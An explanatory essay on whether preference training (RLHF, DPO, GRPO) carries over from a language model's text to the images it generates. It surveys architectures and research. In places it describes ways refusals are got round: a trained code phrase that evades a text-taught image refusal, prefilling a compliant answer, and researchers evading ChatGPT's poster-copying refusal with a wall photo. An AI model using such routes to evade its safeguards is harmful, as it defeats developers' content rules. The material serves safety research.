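# Does RLHF shape the images a language model makes as directly as its text?

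## How language models produce images and how preference training changes them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to favour the answers people prefer. Developers worked it out on text, and it accounts for much of how modern chatbots respond, including their politeness and refusals. Many of the same chatbots now make pictures too. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of the company's image models at 4 billion pictures a week, up from the "more than 3 billion" reported two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Most of what researchers know about RLHF still comes from text. How much it shapes the pictures is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how a given system makes them.

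Developers write rules for what a chatbot may produce, and if training affects images less than text, the images may follow those rules less well. This matters because an image can convey almost anything that text can. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test of the company's image models for dangerous biological and cyber knowledge. The testers took questions written for language models and had the image models draw the answers. Each picture contained a visible scratchpad of reasoning and a final answer, and the testers graded the final answer. A model that can answer questions this way can convey what it knows through images as well as text, and the rules it learned for text may or may not hold for images.

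Training that rewards a certain tone in writing could make a model's written answers a poor guide to tendencies the model still has. If that training doesn't shape images, they might show those tendencies more plainly, or they might just reflect the pictures on the internet. Gloomy robots are common in comics and film, for example, so a model may draw one simply because it has processed thousands of them.

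### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. This stage does not use comparisons between better and worse answers.

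RLHF adds the comparison. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Developers collect many such judgments and fit a reward model to them, usually a second neural network that takes in a request x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The standard fit assumes that a person's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

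P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible.

Then comes the optimisation. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Pushed without limit, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a language model that chases the score far enough ends up with odd text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for straying:

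maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. E is the average over requests and π's answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β controls the size of the penalty for that movement.

In the ideal solution to this problem, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a tactful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the tactful answer two points higher. The tactful answer's probability then rises to about 45% if β is 1, or about 86% if β is 0.5. Related methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rearrange the calculation. Here, "preference training" means RLHF and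 all such related methods.

Both terms of the RLHF objective, the reward and the penalty, depend only on the answers the model gives in training. If every request calls for text and every answer is text, a change in how the model draws affects neither term. Any effect text-only RLHF has on images is therefore a side effect, and the objective does not determine its size or direction.

### Three ways to build a system that draws

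A language model can produce an image if the image is represented as a sequence. An encoder network compresses the image into a grid of small units and replaces each unit with an entry from a fixed list, called an image token, much as a text tokeniser replaces a piece of a word with a number. The language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the tokens one after another, with each depending on the ones before it. A decoder network then turns the finished grid back into pixels. At one token for every patch of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens. That is longer than most chatbot answers, and a single token may determine only the shade of a bit of sky.

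Diffusion is the other common method. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, working on the whole image at once, guided by a text description. Most earlier image generators used this method. In TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who heads Lesan AI, says they spelled badly because lettering takes up a tiny part of most images, so the model learns the patterns that cover more of the pixels.

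Developers have combined these parts in several ways. In one, the user talks to a chat model, which writes a description of the picture, and a separate image model draws from that description. ChatGPT worked this way with DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier line of image generators. In *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, a post for an AI research newsletter, Lambert (2025) recalls that GPT-4o used to rewrite each user's prompt in more detail before passing it to the image model, which helped the final images rank higher with human raters. xAI's image tool works the same way. Its chat model determines when to call the image model, writes the prompt and picks the aspect ratio.

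An example in OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, shows how a chat model can add to a request before passing it to an image model. The user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The chat model restates the request and adds a sentence: "Both animals are cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style." The user had not asked for a heartwarming style, so part of the picture's mood comes from the chat model, even though the image model draws it.

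In a unified multimodal model, one network reads and predicts both text tokens and image tokens, so a reply can alternate between text and images without handing over to a separate image generator. Meta's Chameleon is one such model, although Lambert notes that Meta removed the weights for generating images before releasing it. Even a single network may therefore have some weights that serve only one kind of output.

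The remaining design joins a language model to a diffusion decoder. The language model produces a compressed or rough version of the image, and the decoder turns it into pixels. Roughly, the language model determines what is in the picture and the decoder determines how it looks, though this division can vary. The decoder has its own weights, which training on conversation doesn't change.

Lambert thinks behaviour is far easier to manage when one model is in control. When GPT-4o wrote prompts for DALL·E and a picture included an elephant after the user had asked for none, it was hard to tell whether the rewritten prompt or the image model was at fault. He also expects a native image generator to give a company more control over aligning its images with the rest of its behaviour training. That seems right as a point about engineering, but it leaves open whether training on text alone would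 affect the images.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Commercial systems are hard to place among these designs. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that accepts text, audio, images and video and can generate text, audio and images. ChatGPT users got a new image generator in March 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published the same day, contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and calls it "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT".

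The same document refers to the image generator as a tool, although that passage, taken alone, suggests one network for everything. The "primary chat model" can refuse to trigger image generation, and further checks run after it has made "a call to the 4o image generation tool".

These statements fit more than one arrangement. The chat model and the tool could be the same weights, with the tool call switching the model to image generation. In that case, every round of preference training on conversation also changed the weights that produce images. Or the tool could be a copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI split off after pretraining and then trained for images, in which case the chat model's training after the split did not affect it. OpenAI has not said which arrangement it uses.

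The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), contains a hint. One of its sample images shows a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, and the prompt dictates what she writes. The text is a discussion of modelling text, pixels and sound together "with one big autoregressive transformer" (a transformer is the standard network behind language models). One listed advantage is a "unified post-training stack" (post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining). A listed drawback is that different media pack different amounts of information into each unit, and the proposed fix is to use compressed representations and add a powerful decoder. A diagram in the corner runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion model to pixels.

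That would make GPT-4o a hybrid. Lambert reports similar guesses from outsiders, in which a first pass generates a rough image patch by patch from the top left, and a diffusion model then starts from that image instead of random noise. The whiteboard is weak evidence, though, because its words are a caption that OpenAI had the model render, and they begin with "Suppose". OpenAI also labels the picture as the best of eight attempts.

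OpenAI disclosed less about training. In the launch post, the company says the models learned from the "joint distribution of online images and text", followed by "aggressive post-training". In a passage on demographic bias in the OpenAI addendum, it says it plans to improve its results by adding more diverse examples to the "post-training mixture". So post-training covered images in some form. Neither phrase distinguishes supervised fine-tuning from preference training, though adding examples sounds more like supervised fine-tuning.

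OpenAI has been no more open about the successors. When ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, the company declined to tell reporters what kind of model powered it, according to TechCrunch. The data and training section of the system card for Images 2.5, published that September, lists the data sources, including material that "human trainers" provide or generate, but does not mention the architecture or any preference training.

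In its developer guide, OpenAI lists a dozen chat models that can use the image tool, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and states that a GPT Image model always generates the image. When the small GPT-4.1 nano calls the tool and gpt-image-2 generates the image, the two models almost certainly have different weights. Through this interface, OpenAI's system therefore behaves like a chat model with a separate image model, whatever the internal design of the GPT Image models. It is unknown whether the GPT Image models were derived from a chat model that had already gone through RLHF.

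### Where the training can enter

A little probability makes it possible to be exact about the routes without knowing the architecture. Take everything the system writes before the picture, such as a refusal, a plan or a rewritten prompt, and call it the text. Then

p(text, image | request) = p(text | request) × p(image | request, text)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for all of the designs. The text factor, p(text | request), is the probability that the system writes a particular text given the request. The image factor, p(image | request, text), is the probability that it then draws a particular image given both the request and that text. In a unified model, one network supplies both factors. In a two-model system, a separate network supplies each factor, and if the image model doesn't receive the user's original request, the image factor becomes p(image | text).

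In direct training, people or a reward model score finished images, and those scores are used to update the weights. The answer y in the RLHF objective now includes an image, so the image factor receives its own signal. A developer with two separate models could also use image scores to train the one that writes the prompts. This still counts as direct training because the images are scored, even though the training changes the text factor.

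The shared-weight route exists only where the same weights supply both factors. Text-only RLHF moves the weights, written θ, by a small step Δθ. The log-probability of any particular image then shifts by approximately

∇θ log p(image | request, text) · Δθ

The first term is the direction in weight space that would make the image more likely, and the product measures how far the text update points in that direction. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the image's probability barely changes. Rewarding something in text makes its counterpart in images more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. No theorem determines the overlap in a large network between, say, declining to write an insult and declining to draw one, so only experiments can measure it.

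The written-text route changes the text that goes into the image factor, but not the factor itself. The heartwarming otter is a mild case, and refusal is the extreme one, because a chat model that declines to call the tool produces no picture. This route can affect the image more when a system writes more before it draws. In the "thinking mode" of Images 2.0, the model plans the composition and checks the number of objects before it starts drawing, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that release, the company trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. OpenAI credits this training for the thinking mode producing a smaller share of rule-breaking images than the faster instant mode. This looks like the written-text route, although OpenAI does not state whether the training also scored images.

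An outside filter is a separate classifier or monitor that blocks a request or a finished image. It changes which pictures reach the user but leaves both factors as they were, so if the developer switches it off, the model draws exactly what it drew before. OpenAI has used the word "refusal" both for the chat model declining a request and for a filter blocking one. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI attributes refusals to the chat model and its post-training, and lists the blocking of prompts and outputs separately. In the card for Images 2.0, the "upstream refusals" come from OpenAI's safety classifiers. The user gets no picture in either case, but only a refusal by the chat model itself is evidence of what training did to the model.

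Each design leaves different routes open:

| Design | Written-text route | Shared-weight route | Weights that direct training could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with a separate image model | Open | Closed, unless the image model began as a copy of a chat model after RLHF | The image model's, or the prompt writer's |
| One network for text and image tokens | Open if the model writes before it draws | Open | Those of the shared network |
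| Language model with a diffusion decoder | Open if the model writes before it draws | Open for the language model, closed for the decoder | Those of either part, or both |

### Directly and deeply

How directly training acts on images depends on where the training signal enters. Its depth is a separate matter of how much the images change, which we can learn by comparing images from before and after training. People easily confuse the two because a direct signal sounds as if it should be strong.

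Training on text alone could change a model's images substantially without changing the image factor. In OpenAI's bias tests of GPT-4o, 21% of the people pictured were women when the prompt asked for an individual without naming a gender ("a doctor", for instance). Suppose, for illustration, that the image factor produces a woman 21% of the time when the text leaves gender open, and follows the text when it names a gender. If further training on text alone led the chat model to specify a woman in 40% of its prompts and leave gender open in the rest, the share of women would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.21, or about 53%, more than double the original share.

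Conversely, preference training could act directly on an image model without changing whom it depicts. If a developer had people score a million pictures for sharpness and pleasant colour and trained the model on those scores, the pictures would look better, but the share of women among the doctors might stay at 21%.

So RLHF may have changed a model's images even if the company never scored one, and heavy training on image scores doesn't guarantee that the images follow the same rules as the text. RLHF acts directly on text, but even there its effect can be small. With β at 5, the probability of the tactful answer in the earlier example rises only from 10% to about 14%. The depth of the change can also vary between traits within a single model, so a fair comparison between text and images has to name the trait, such as the gender the model gives a doctor or whether it will explain a weapon.

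## The view that training on text barely reaches images

On one view, text-only RLHF has little effect on the images a model makes, because the model learned to draw using other data and nobody has rewarded or penalised its drawings. For example, if a developer uses text-only RLHF to teach a chat model not to write insults, the model may still draw a cruel caricature of a coworker when a user asks for one.

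Training on text could leave images almost unchanged even if one network produces both. There are many ways to change the network's weights so that a polite refusal becomes more likely. Some would alter a general representation of cruelty that the network also uses to generate images. Others would only link certain words in a request to certain words in a reply. If both kinds of change have the same effect on text answers, the RLHF objective doesn't favour the first kind.

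Unified models also share fewer parts between text and images than the name suggests. Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that predicts image tokens one after another, has one encoder for images it reads, a different one for images it makes, and a separate output layer for choosing image tokens. Text and images share only the language backbone. How much training on text changes the images therefore depends largely on whether that backbone has a single representation of cruelty, or one for writing and another for drawing.

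### Drawing a poster and describing it

Much of the evidence for separate representations comes from *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025). Aphasia is an inability to produce or understand language. Modal aphasia is their term for when a model can draw something accurately but can't describe it in words.

Their first test used ChatGPT-5 and nine film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. In one conversation they asked for a picture of the poster. ChatGPT often refuses to copy posters on copyright grounds, so they uploaded a photo of a white wall and asked how the poster would look hanging there. In a separate conversation they asked for an accurate written description of the poster, with no image to look at and no web search.

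Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared each picture and each description with the real poster and listed the details that mattered. It merged these details into one checklist per poster and graded the picture and the description against it. Aerni and colleagues repeated the process three times and checked the results by hand. The pictures failed about 6% of the checklist items, and the descriptions failed 45%.

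The errors in the descriptions were often large. For the second Harry Potter poster, the picture got 16 of 17 graded items right. The description gave Harry a wand instead of the poster's sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the poster. None of the nine pictures contained an invented character.

The checklist does exaggerate the gap a little. Whenever a description or a picture included something invented, the absence of that invention became a checklist item, and nearly all the inventions came from the descriptions. In the one round of grading for which Aerni and colleagues give full counts, the descriptions failed 35% of the other items and the pictures failed 5%, which is still a very large gap.

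A more serious problem is that ChatGPT-5 may call a separate image model. Aerni and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think such a model would work from a representation that text and images share. If the image model is separate, the poster test may only compare what two models have memorised. Web pages usually show a film poster next to the title and rarely describe it, so it wouldn't be surprising if the image model had learned more about posters than the text model.

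### Six hundred invented people

To rule this out, Aerni and colleagues used two open models, the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and the 1.5-billion-parameter Harmon, which fills in a masked image over several passes. They trained only the language backbone of each model and froze everything else, so whatever the models learned had to be in weights that also produce text.

Aerni and colleagues made 600 portraits of fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each portrait got a random name, and the models learned to draw the portrait from the name. They usually drew the right features. But when asked multiple-choice questions about a named person's eyes or hair, they were only about a third as accurate as when drawing, and barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

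A model could do well at drawing these portraits by memorising each one whole. The next dataset tested for this with 840 simple images, each showing a shape in one corner of a coloured, patterned background. Every shape, corner, colour and pattern had a made-up name; a triangle, for example, was a "leamasifer". The models trained on 80% of the combinations and could then draw most of the others, so they had learned what each word meant in a picture. When asked which ordinary word matched the made-up one, they were again close to guessing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner 97% of the time but named the correct corner less than 25% of the time, which is worse than chance.

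Harmon is poor at text in general, which could explain some of its failures. As a check, Aerni and colleagues gave it a description of each face with the features in German and asked the same questions. Harmon did clearly better than chance, so it could handle the format.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, found a similar gap in three newer models. They invented 350 facts of seven kinds, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt, and showed each fact in the training pictures but never stated it in the captions. The models later drew the facts correctly 31% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, but answered text questions about them correctly only 9% to 20% of the time. Guessing would score 16%. One of the three, SenseNova-U1, drew 88% of the shirt numbers correctly but answered none of the questions about them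 correctly.

Li and colleagues also narrowed the gap. For half of the invented things, they added training examples in which the model draws a picture, examines it and answers a question, all in one reply. They then tested the other half. One model, GLM-Omni, answered 15% of those questions correctly without the extra examples and 27% with them, or 41% if it could draw before answering. So the separation seems to depend partly on the training data, and developers may be able to reduce it by mixing writing and drawing in the same training examples.

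In all of these experiments, the models learned from pictures and were tested in words. Text-only RLHF goes the other way, from words to pictures, and transfer doesn't have to be symmetrical. Even within text, a model that has learned "A is B" often fails at questions that start from B, which is known as the reversal curse. Aerni and colleagues think modal aphasia has a similar cause: the training data mostly presents the two things in one order.

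### Training a model to refuse

The last experiment in *Modal Aphasia* does go from text to images. In its scenario, a company wants its model to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for harmful content, but doesn't know that people on a forum have a code phrase for feet.

Aerni and colleagues simulated this with Janus-Pro. They first used 50 photographs to train it to draw feet in response to "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google. They then did the safety training entirely in text, teaching the model to answer 110 requests for pictures of feet, some with deliberate misspellings, with the same one-sentence refusal. To stop it from refusing everything, they added 110 harmless requests, which it learned to answer with an agreeable sentence followed by the marker that starts an image.

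The trained models refused 89% of plainly worded requests for a foot or a pair of feet, but only 24% of requests that used the code phrase.

That 24% is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Two of the three models never refused the code phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time, which means the refusal mostly carried over in that run. All three refused the code phrase less often than the plain word, so the gap is probably real, but three runs give only a very rough idea of its usual size.

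Aerni and colleagues also tested whether the models could still draw feet. They inserted the start-of-image marker themselves, so the models could not write a refusal first. The models drew recognisable feet, and safety training had not reduced their ability to do so. As the view predicts, training had changed the text factor but left the image factor roughly the same for this subject.

However, refusals in text have the same weakness. An attacker who supplies the first few words of a compliant answer can often get a chat model to finish it, even though the model was trained on text to refuse. The forced drawings may show that refusal training is shallow in any medium. Aerni and colleagues also left out the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that they had used throughout the safety training, which may have weakened the training's effect.

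The result with the code phrase is ambiguous too. Aerni and colleagues attribute it to modal aphasia: the model learned the phrase through pictures, so it couldn't connect it to a rule about the word "feet". But the model may have learned to refuse only when it encounters "feet" or something spelled like it. In that case it would fail to refuse requests that use an unfamiliar synonym, even in a conversation with no pictures. One way to find out would be to teach the model in text that "secondary balance units" are feet and then test whether it refuses the phrase, but the experiment had no such control.

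The safety training also used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. The model imitated fixed responses to 220 requests and never got feedback on its own answers. Commercial preference training covers far more requests, with much more varied wording, and might produce a refusal that depends on the subject instead of the word. A real product's refusals may therefore be less brittle.

### Facts taught in text

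Other researchers have taught models facts in text and then tested whether those facts appear in the pictures the models make. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) invented characters and fine-tuned several models on their profiles. One character, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. After confirming in text that the models had learned the profiles, they asked for pictures such as "Kaelorix's favorite fruit".

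Janus-Pro got the portraits right 4% of the time, and the best model, Blip3o, 16%. Janus-Pro is the only one of the four models tested that predicts text and image tokens in a single sequence, so sharing more of the network doesn't seem to have helped. The models differ in many other ways, though, and a portrait counted as right only if skin colour, hair colour, gender and age were all correct.

When BAGEL, another of the four, reasoned in text before drawing, its score rose from 6% to 44%. Writing first also helped with arithmetic tasks, such as drawing as many erasers as the answer to 3 − 2, and with some logic puzzles. Across these tasks, BAGEL succeeded 3% of the time when it drew immediately and 51% when it worked out the answer in writing first.

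Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, ran a larger test with 2,971 facts. They used methods that directly edit weights in a few middle layers of the language model, rather than fine-tuning, to make it, for instance, complete a sentence about the colour of apples with "blue". They then asked for a picture without mentioning the colour. Every model they tested was a language model joined to a diffusion decoder, and the edits didn't change the decoder.

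The edits worked up to 92% of the time in text for some kinds of fact. The best overall result in pictures was 18.5%, from a model whose edits worked 76% of the time in text. Writing first helped, as it did in the experiments on BAGEL. Ovis-U1, another of the models, went from about 10% to 28% when it explained the relevant fact before drawing.

But many of these edits hadn't worked very well in text either. The text test only checked whether the first token of the answer was right. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original wording with a prompt that put the same object in a realistic scene, success in text fell by roughly 70%. When the edited Ovis-U1 wrote its explanation, it stated the new fact 54% of the time, compared with 72% on the original test. So some of the apparent gap between text and pictures comes from differences in wording, which makes the narrow reading of the feet experiment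 more plausible.

The view works well for the shared-weight route, at least for individual facts, because a fact that is only in the weights rarely turns up in the picture. But it underrates the written-text route, in which the model writes before it draws. Results from BAGEL and Ovis-U1 suggest that this route can have a large effect, so the view is a poor description of products that use it.

### Preference training on written answers

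None of the experiments so far used preference training. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) applied one form of it, DPO, to Janus-Pro. They collected 1,300 pairs of written answers to questions about photographs and treated as preferred the answer that covered more of the photo's known contents. They trained the model on these pairs through adapters, small sets of added weights, in its language backbone.

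The 7-billion-parameter model's answers improved from 2.49 to 2.75 on a scale from 0 to 6, although about two fifths of that gain came from writing longer answers. Rao and Rachuri tested the pictures with CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The score went from 26.87 to 26.82, a change well within chance (p = 0.86). In a 1-billion-parameter version, it fell by 0.25, about the size of the measurement error.

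This is the closest test of the view so far, and the result fits it. But Rao and Rachuri also tried preference training on images, and that didn't raise the larger model's CLIPScore either (it fell by 0.13). If training on images doesn't raise the score, text training's failure to raise it is weak evidence that training on text barely affects images.

Rao and Rachuri also compared the gradients of the two kinds of training, meaning the directions in which each would push the shared weights. They took the cosine of the angle between the gradients, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The average was −0.0001, and they conclude that text answers and images occupy separate parts of the weight space. However, two batches of image training had an average cosine of only 0.006 with each other. Values near zero are normal in a space with so many dimensions, so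 a low cosine doesn't rule out some shared effect.

Averaging over a whole image can also hide differences between its parts. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layers*, looked at those parts separately, using ordinary training instead of DPO. In Janus-Pro, the first quarter of the image tokens, which mostly fix the layout, had an average cosine of −0.11 with training on image understanding. For the last quarter, which mostly fills in texture, it was −0.01. In Show-o, another unified model, the figures were −0.18 and −0.02. So training a model to answer questions about images does push on the weights that lay out its pictures, on average in the wrong direction. This interference doesn't mean that anything the model learned about answering questions shows up in its images.

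It is also unclear how much these angles matter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* by training a small model to describe and draw coloured grids in 63 different setups. The overall angle between the gradients early in training did not reliably predict how well the finished model did the two tasks. Artificially reducing the conflict didn't improve the result either.

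All of this evidence is about facts, a refusal or picture quality, but RLHF also changes a model's manner. A fact about Kaelorix is one of millions of separate associations, and there is little reason to expect it to show up outside the kind of output the model was trained to put it in. A habit of being gentle affects nearly every answer, and it might depend on something the model also uses to generate images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that recent studies often reach different conclusions on the broader question of how knowledge flows between language, image understanding and image generation.

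Rao and Rachuri's test could easily have missed a change in how the model depicts things. It used CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a description such as "a dog on a sofa". If the training had made the dog look happier, the score would hardly have changed.

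## The view that images receive preference training of their own

Many image generators have had preference training of their own. Since at least 2023, researchers have trained them on comparisons between pictures, using much the same mathematics as for text. On this view, asking how far RLHF carries over from text to images starts from a false premise, because the developer may have scored the images too. Whether text-only RLHF affects a model's images matters most when the images have had no such training.

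The view is compatible with most of the evidence for separate representations. A model could have entirely separate representations for drawing and writing, and direct training would still change its pictures, because the signal reaches the image factor without going through text. The effect on the pictures then depends on which judgments went into the scores.

### Learning from pairs of images

DPO leaves out the reward model that standard RLHF needs. It takes the ideal solution to the RLHF objective and rearranges it to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

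r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

The last term depends on the request but not on the answer, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same request. Putting this into the formula for human preferences gives a loss for each pair, where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z):

L = −log σ(β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

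Before training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training triples the probability of A and cuts that of B to a third, the difference inside the brackets becomes log 9, σ gives 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.11.

The loss depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's. It would also be 0.11 if A became half as likely as before and B one-eighteenth as likely. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

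The formula also works when A and B are images. In a model that predicts image tokens one after another, the log-probability of a picture is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as it is for a sentence, though the sum is longer. If each token in a 576-token picture becomes 1% more likely, the whole picture becomes about 300 times more likely, so tiny changes spread over the image can greatly change the loss.

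Diffusion models need a workaround, because they don't provide a cheap way to calculate the probability of a finished picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2023, uses prediction errors instead. It adds noise to both pictures and has the model predict the noise. Let e be the squared error of the model in training and e₀ that of the frozen copy. The loss is then

L = −log σ(−κ [(e(A) − e₀(A)) − (e(B) − e₀(B))])

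where κ combines β with a weight for the amount of noise. The loss falls when the model gets better at restoring the preferred picture than at restoring the rejected one, each measured against the frozen copy.

### Learning from groups of images

DPO usually works through a fixed set of pairs. GRPO has the model make new pictures throughout training and compares them with each other. Take a request for three red apples on a blue plate. The model draws four pictures, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each picture its advantage:

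| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training then makes the tokens of pictures 1 and 2 more likely and those of pictures 3 and 4 less likely, in proportion to the advantages. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model drew the picture. GRPO maximises the average of

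min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

minus the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. Here A stands for the advantage, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing more from a token in picture 1 once that token is 20% more likely than it was. This stops one batch of four pictures from changing the model too much.

Every token in a picture gets the same advantage. If a picture has two apples instead of the three requested, the tokens for a well-drawn plate get the same negative advantage as the tokens where the third apple should have been. Over thousands of requests this mostly averages out, because well-drawn plates appear in good pictures as often as in bad ones.

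Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small gap in scores count as much as a large one. Suppose the four scores are 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. The advantages are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst pictures produces as strong a push as the earlier gap of 0.6. If the small gap is only noise in the reward model, GRPO still trains on it. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request except through the penalty.

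GRPO also works on diffusion models and on flow models, a close relative in which the network learns to move in a straight line from noise to picture. It treats each sampling step as it would a token. A flow model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, which leaves no probabilities to raise or lower, so a little fresh noise is added at every step. The next step is then drawn from a bell curve whose mean the network supplies, and its probability is easy to calculate. GRPO applies the finished picture's advantage to all the steps that led to it.

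### What this training has done to images

An early large-scale example is Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model from Stability AI. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to it through adapters and trained the 8-billion-parameter version for 2,000 steps. They report prettier pictures and better spelling. On GenEval, an automatic benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, the score at 512 by 512 pixels rose from 0.68 to 0.71 out of 1.

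The training improved some traits but not others. The score for counting rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and the score for colours from 0.74 to 0.83, but the score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

Researchers have since applied the method to unified models. *UniGen* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that generates images by filling in masked tokens and whose training included a DPO stage. For each prompt, the model generated 20 images, and an automatic scorer picked the best and the worst, which became the preferred and rejected images. This stage used about 18,000 prompts, divided equally between short, medium and long ones.

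Tian and colleagues scored these pictures automatically, without any human comparisons. For the short prompts, they used GenEval's own metrics. For the rest, a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, broke each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a picture's score was the share answered yes. This is preference training in the sense used here, but the preferences come from a model and concern only whether the picture matches the prompt.

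With 64 pairs in a batch and one pass through the data, the stage took fewer than 300 updates. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.73, a bigger gain than supervised fine-tuning had given the same model (0.55 to 0.63). On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the score rose from 82.8 to 84.9 out of 100. Training on the same pairs also raised the GenEval score of Show-o, another unified model, from 0.56 to 0.64.

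DPO on images substantially changed the images UniGen made, but its scores on the eight tests of answering questions about images each moved by no more than 0.6 points. One would expect this if the model's images and written answers depend on largely separate parts of it.

*OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) went further and had the model act as its own judge. The main test was on Janus-Pro, the open model in the feet experiment. Janus-Pro writes a prompt and an altered version of it, with an object or attribute replaced, swapped or dropped, then draws one picture from each. It then breaks the original prompt into yes-or-no questions and answers them about both pictures. A pair is usable only if the picture from the original prompt scores well and the other one fails at least one question. This left 20,000 pairs from 25,000 prompts.

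The training used SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy of the model and averages over tokens instead of summing. In the version used by Oh and colleagues, tokens showing the named objects counted up to twice as much as the background. They also added ordinary supervised training on the preferred pictures, because a sequence of image tokens must form a coherent whole. This supervised training should also reduce DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less likely.

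For the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the colour accuracy score on the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark rose from 0.52 to 0.86. The GenEval score rose much less, from 0.80 to 0.83.

| Model | Source of the preferences | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 (8 billion parameters) | Preference data, through Diffusion-DPO | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| UniGen | GenEval's metrics and a vision-language model | 0.63 | 0.73 |
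| Show-o | The pairs made for UniGen | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Janus-Pro (1 billion parameters) | Its own answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) | Its own answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Oh and colleagues describe two systems that use GRPO: T2I-R1, which uses it with several reward models, and FocusDiff, which combines it with supervised fine-tuning and image-editing data. They report that their own method performs about as well as these with much less computation.

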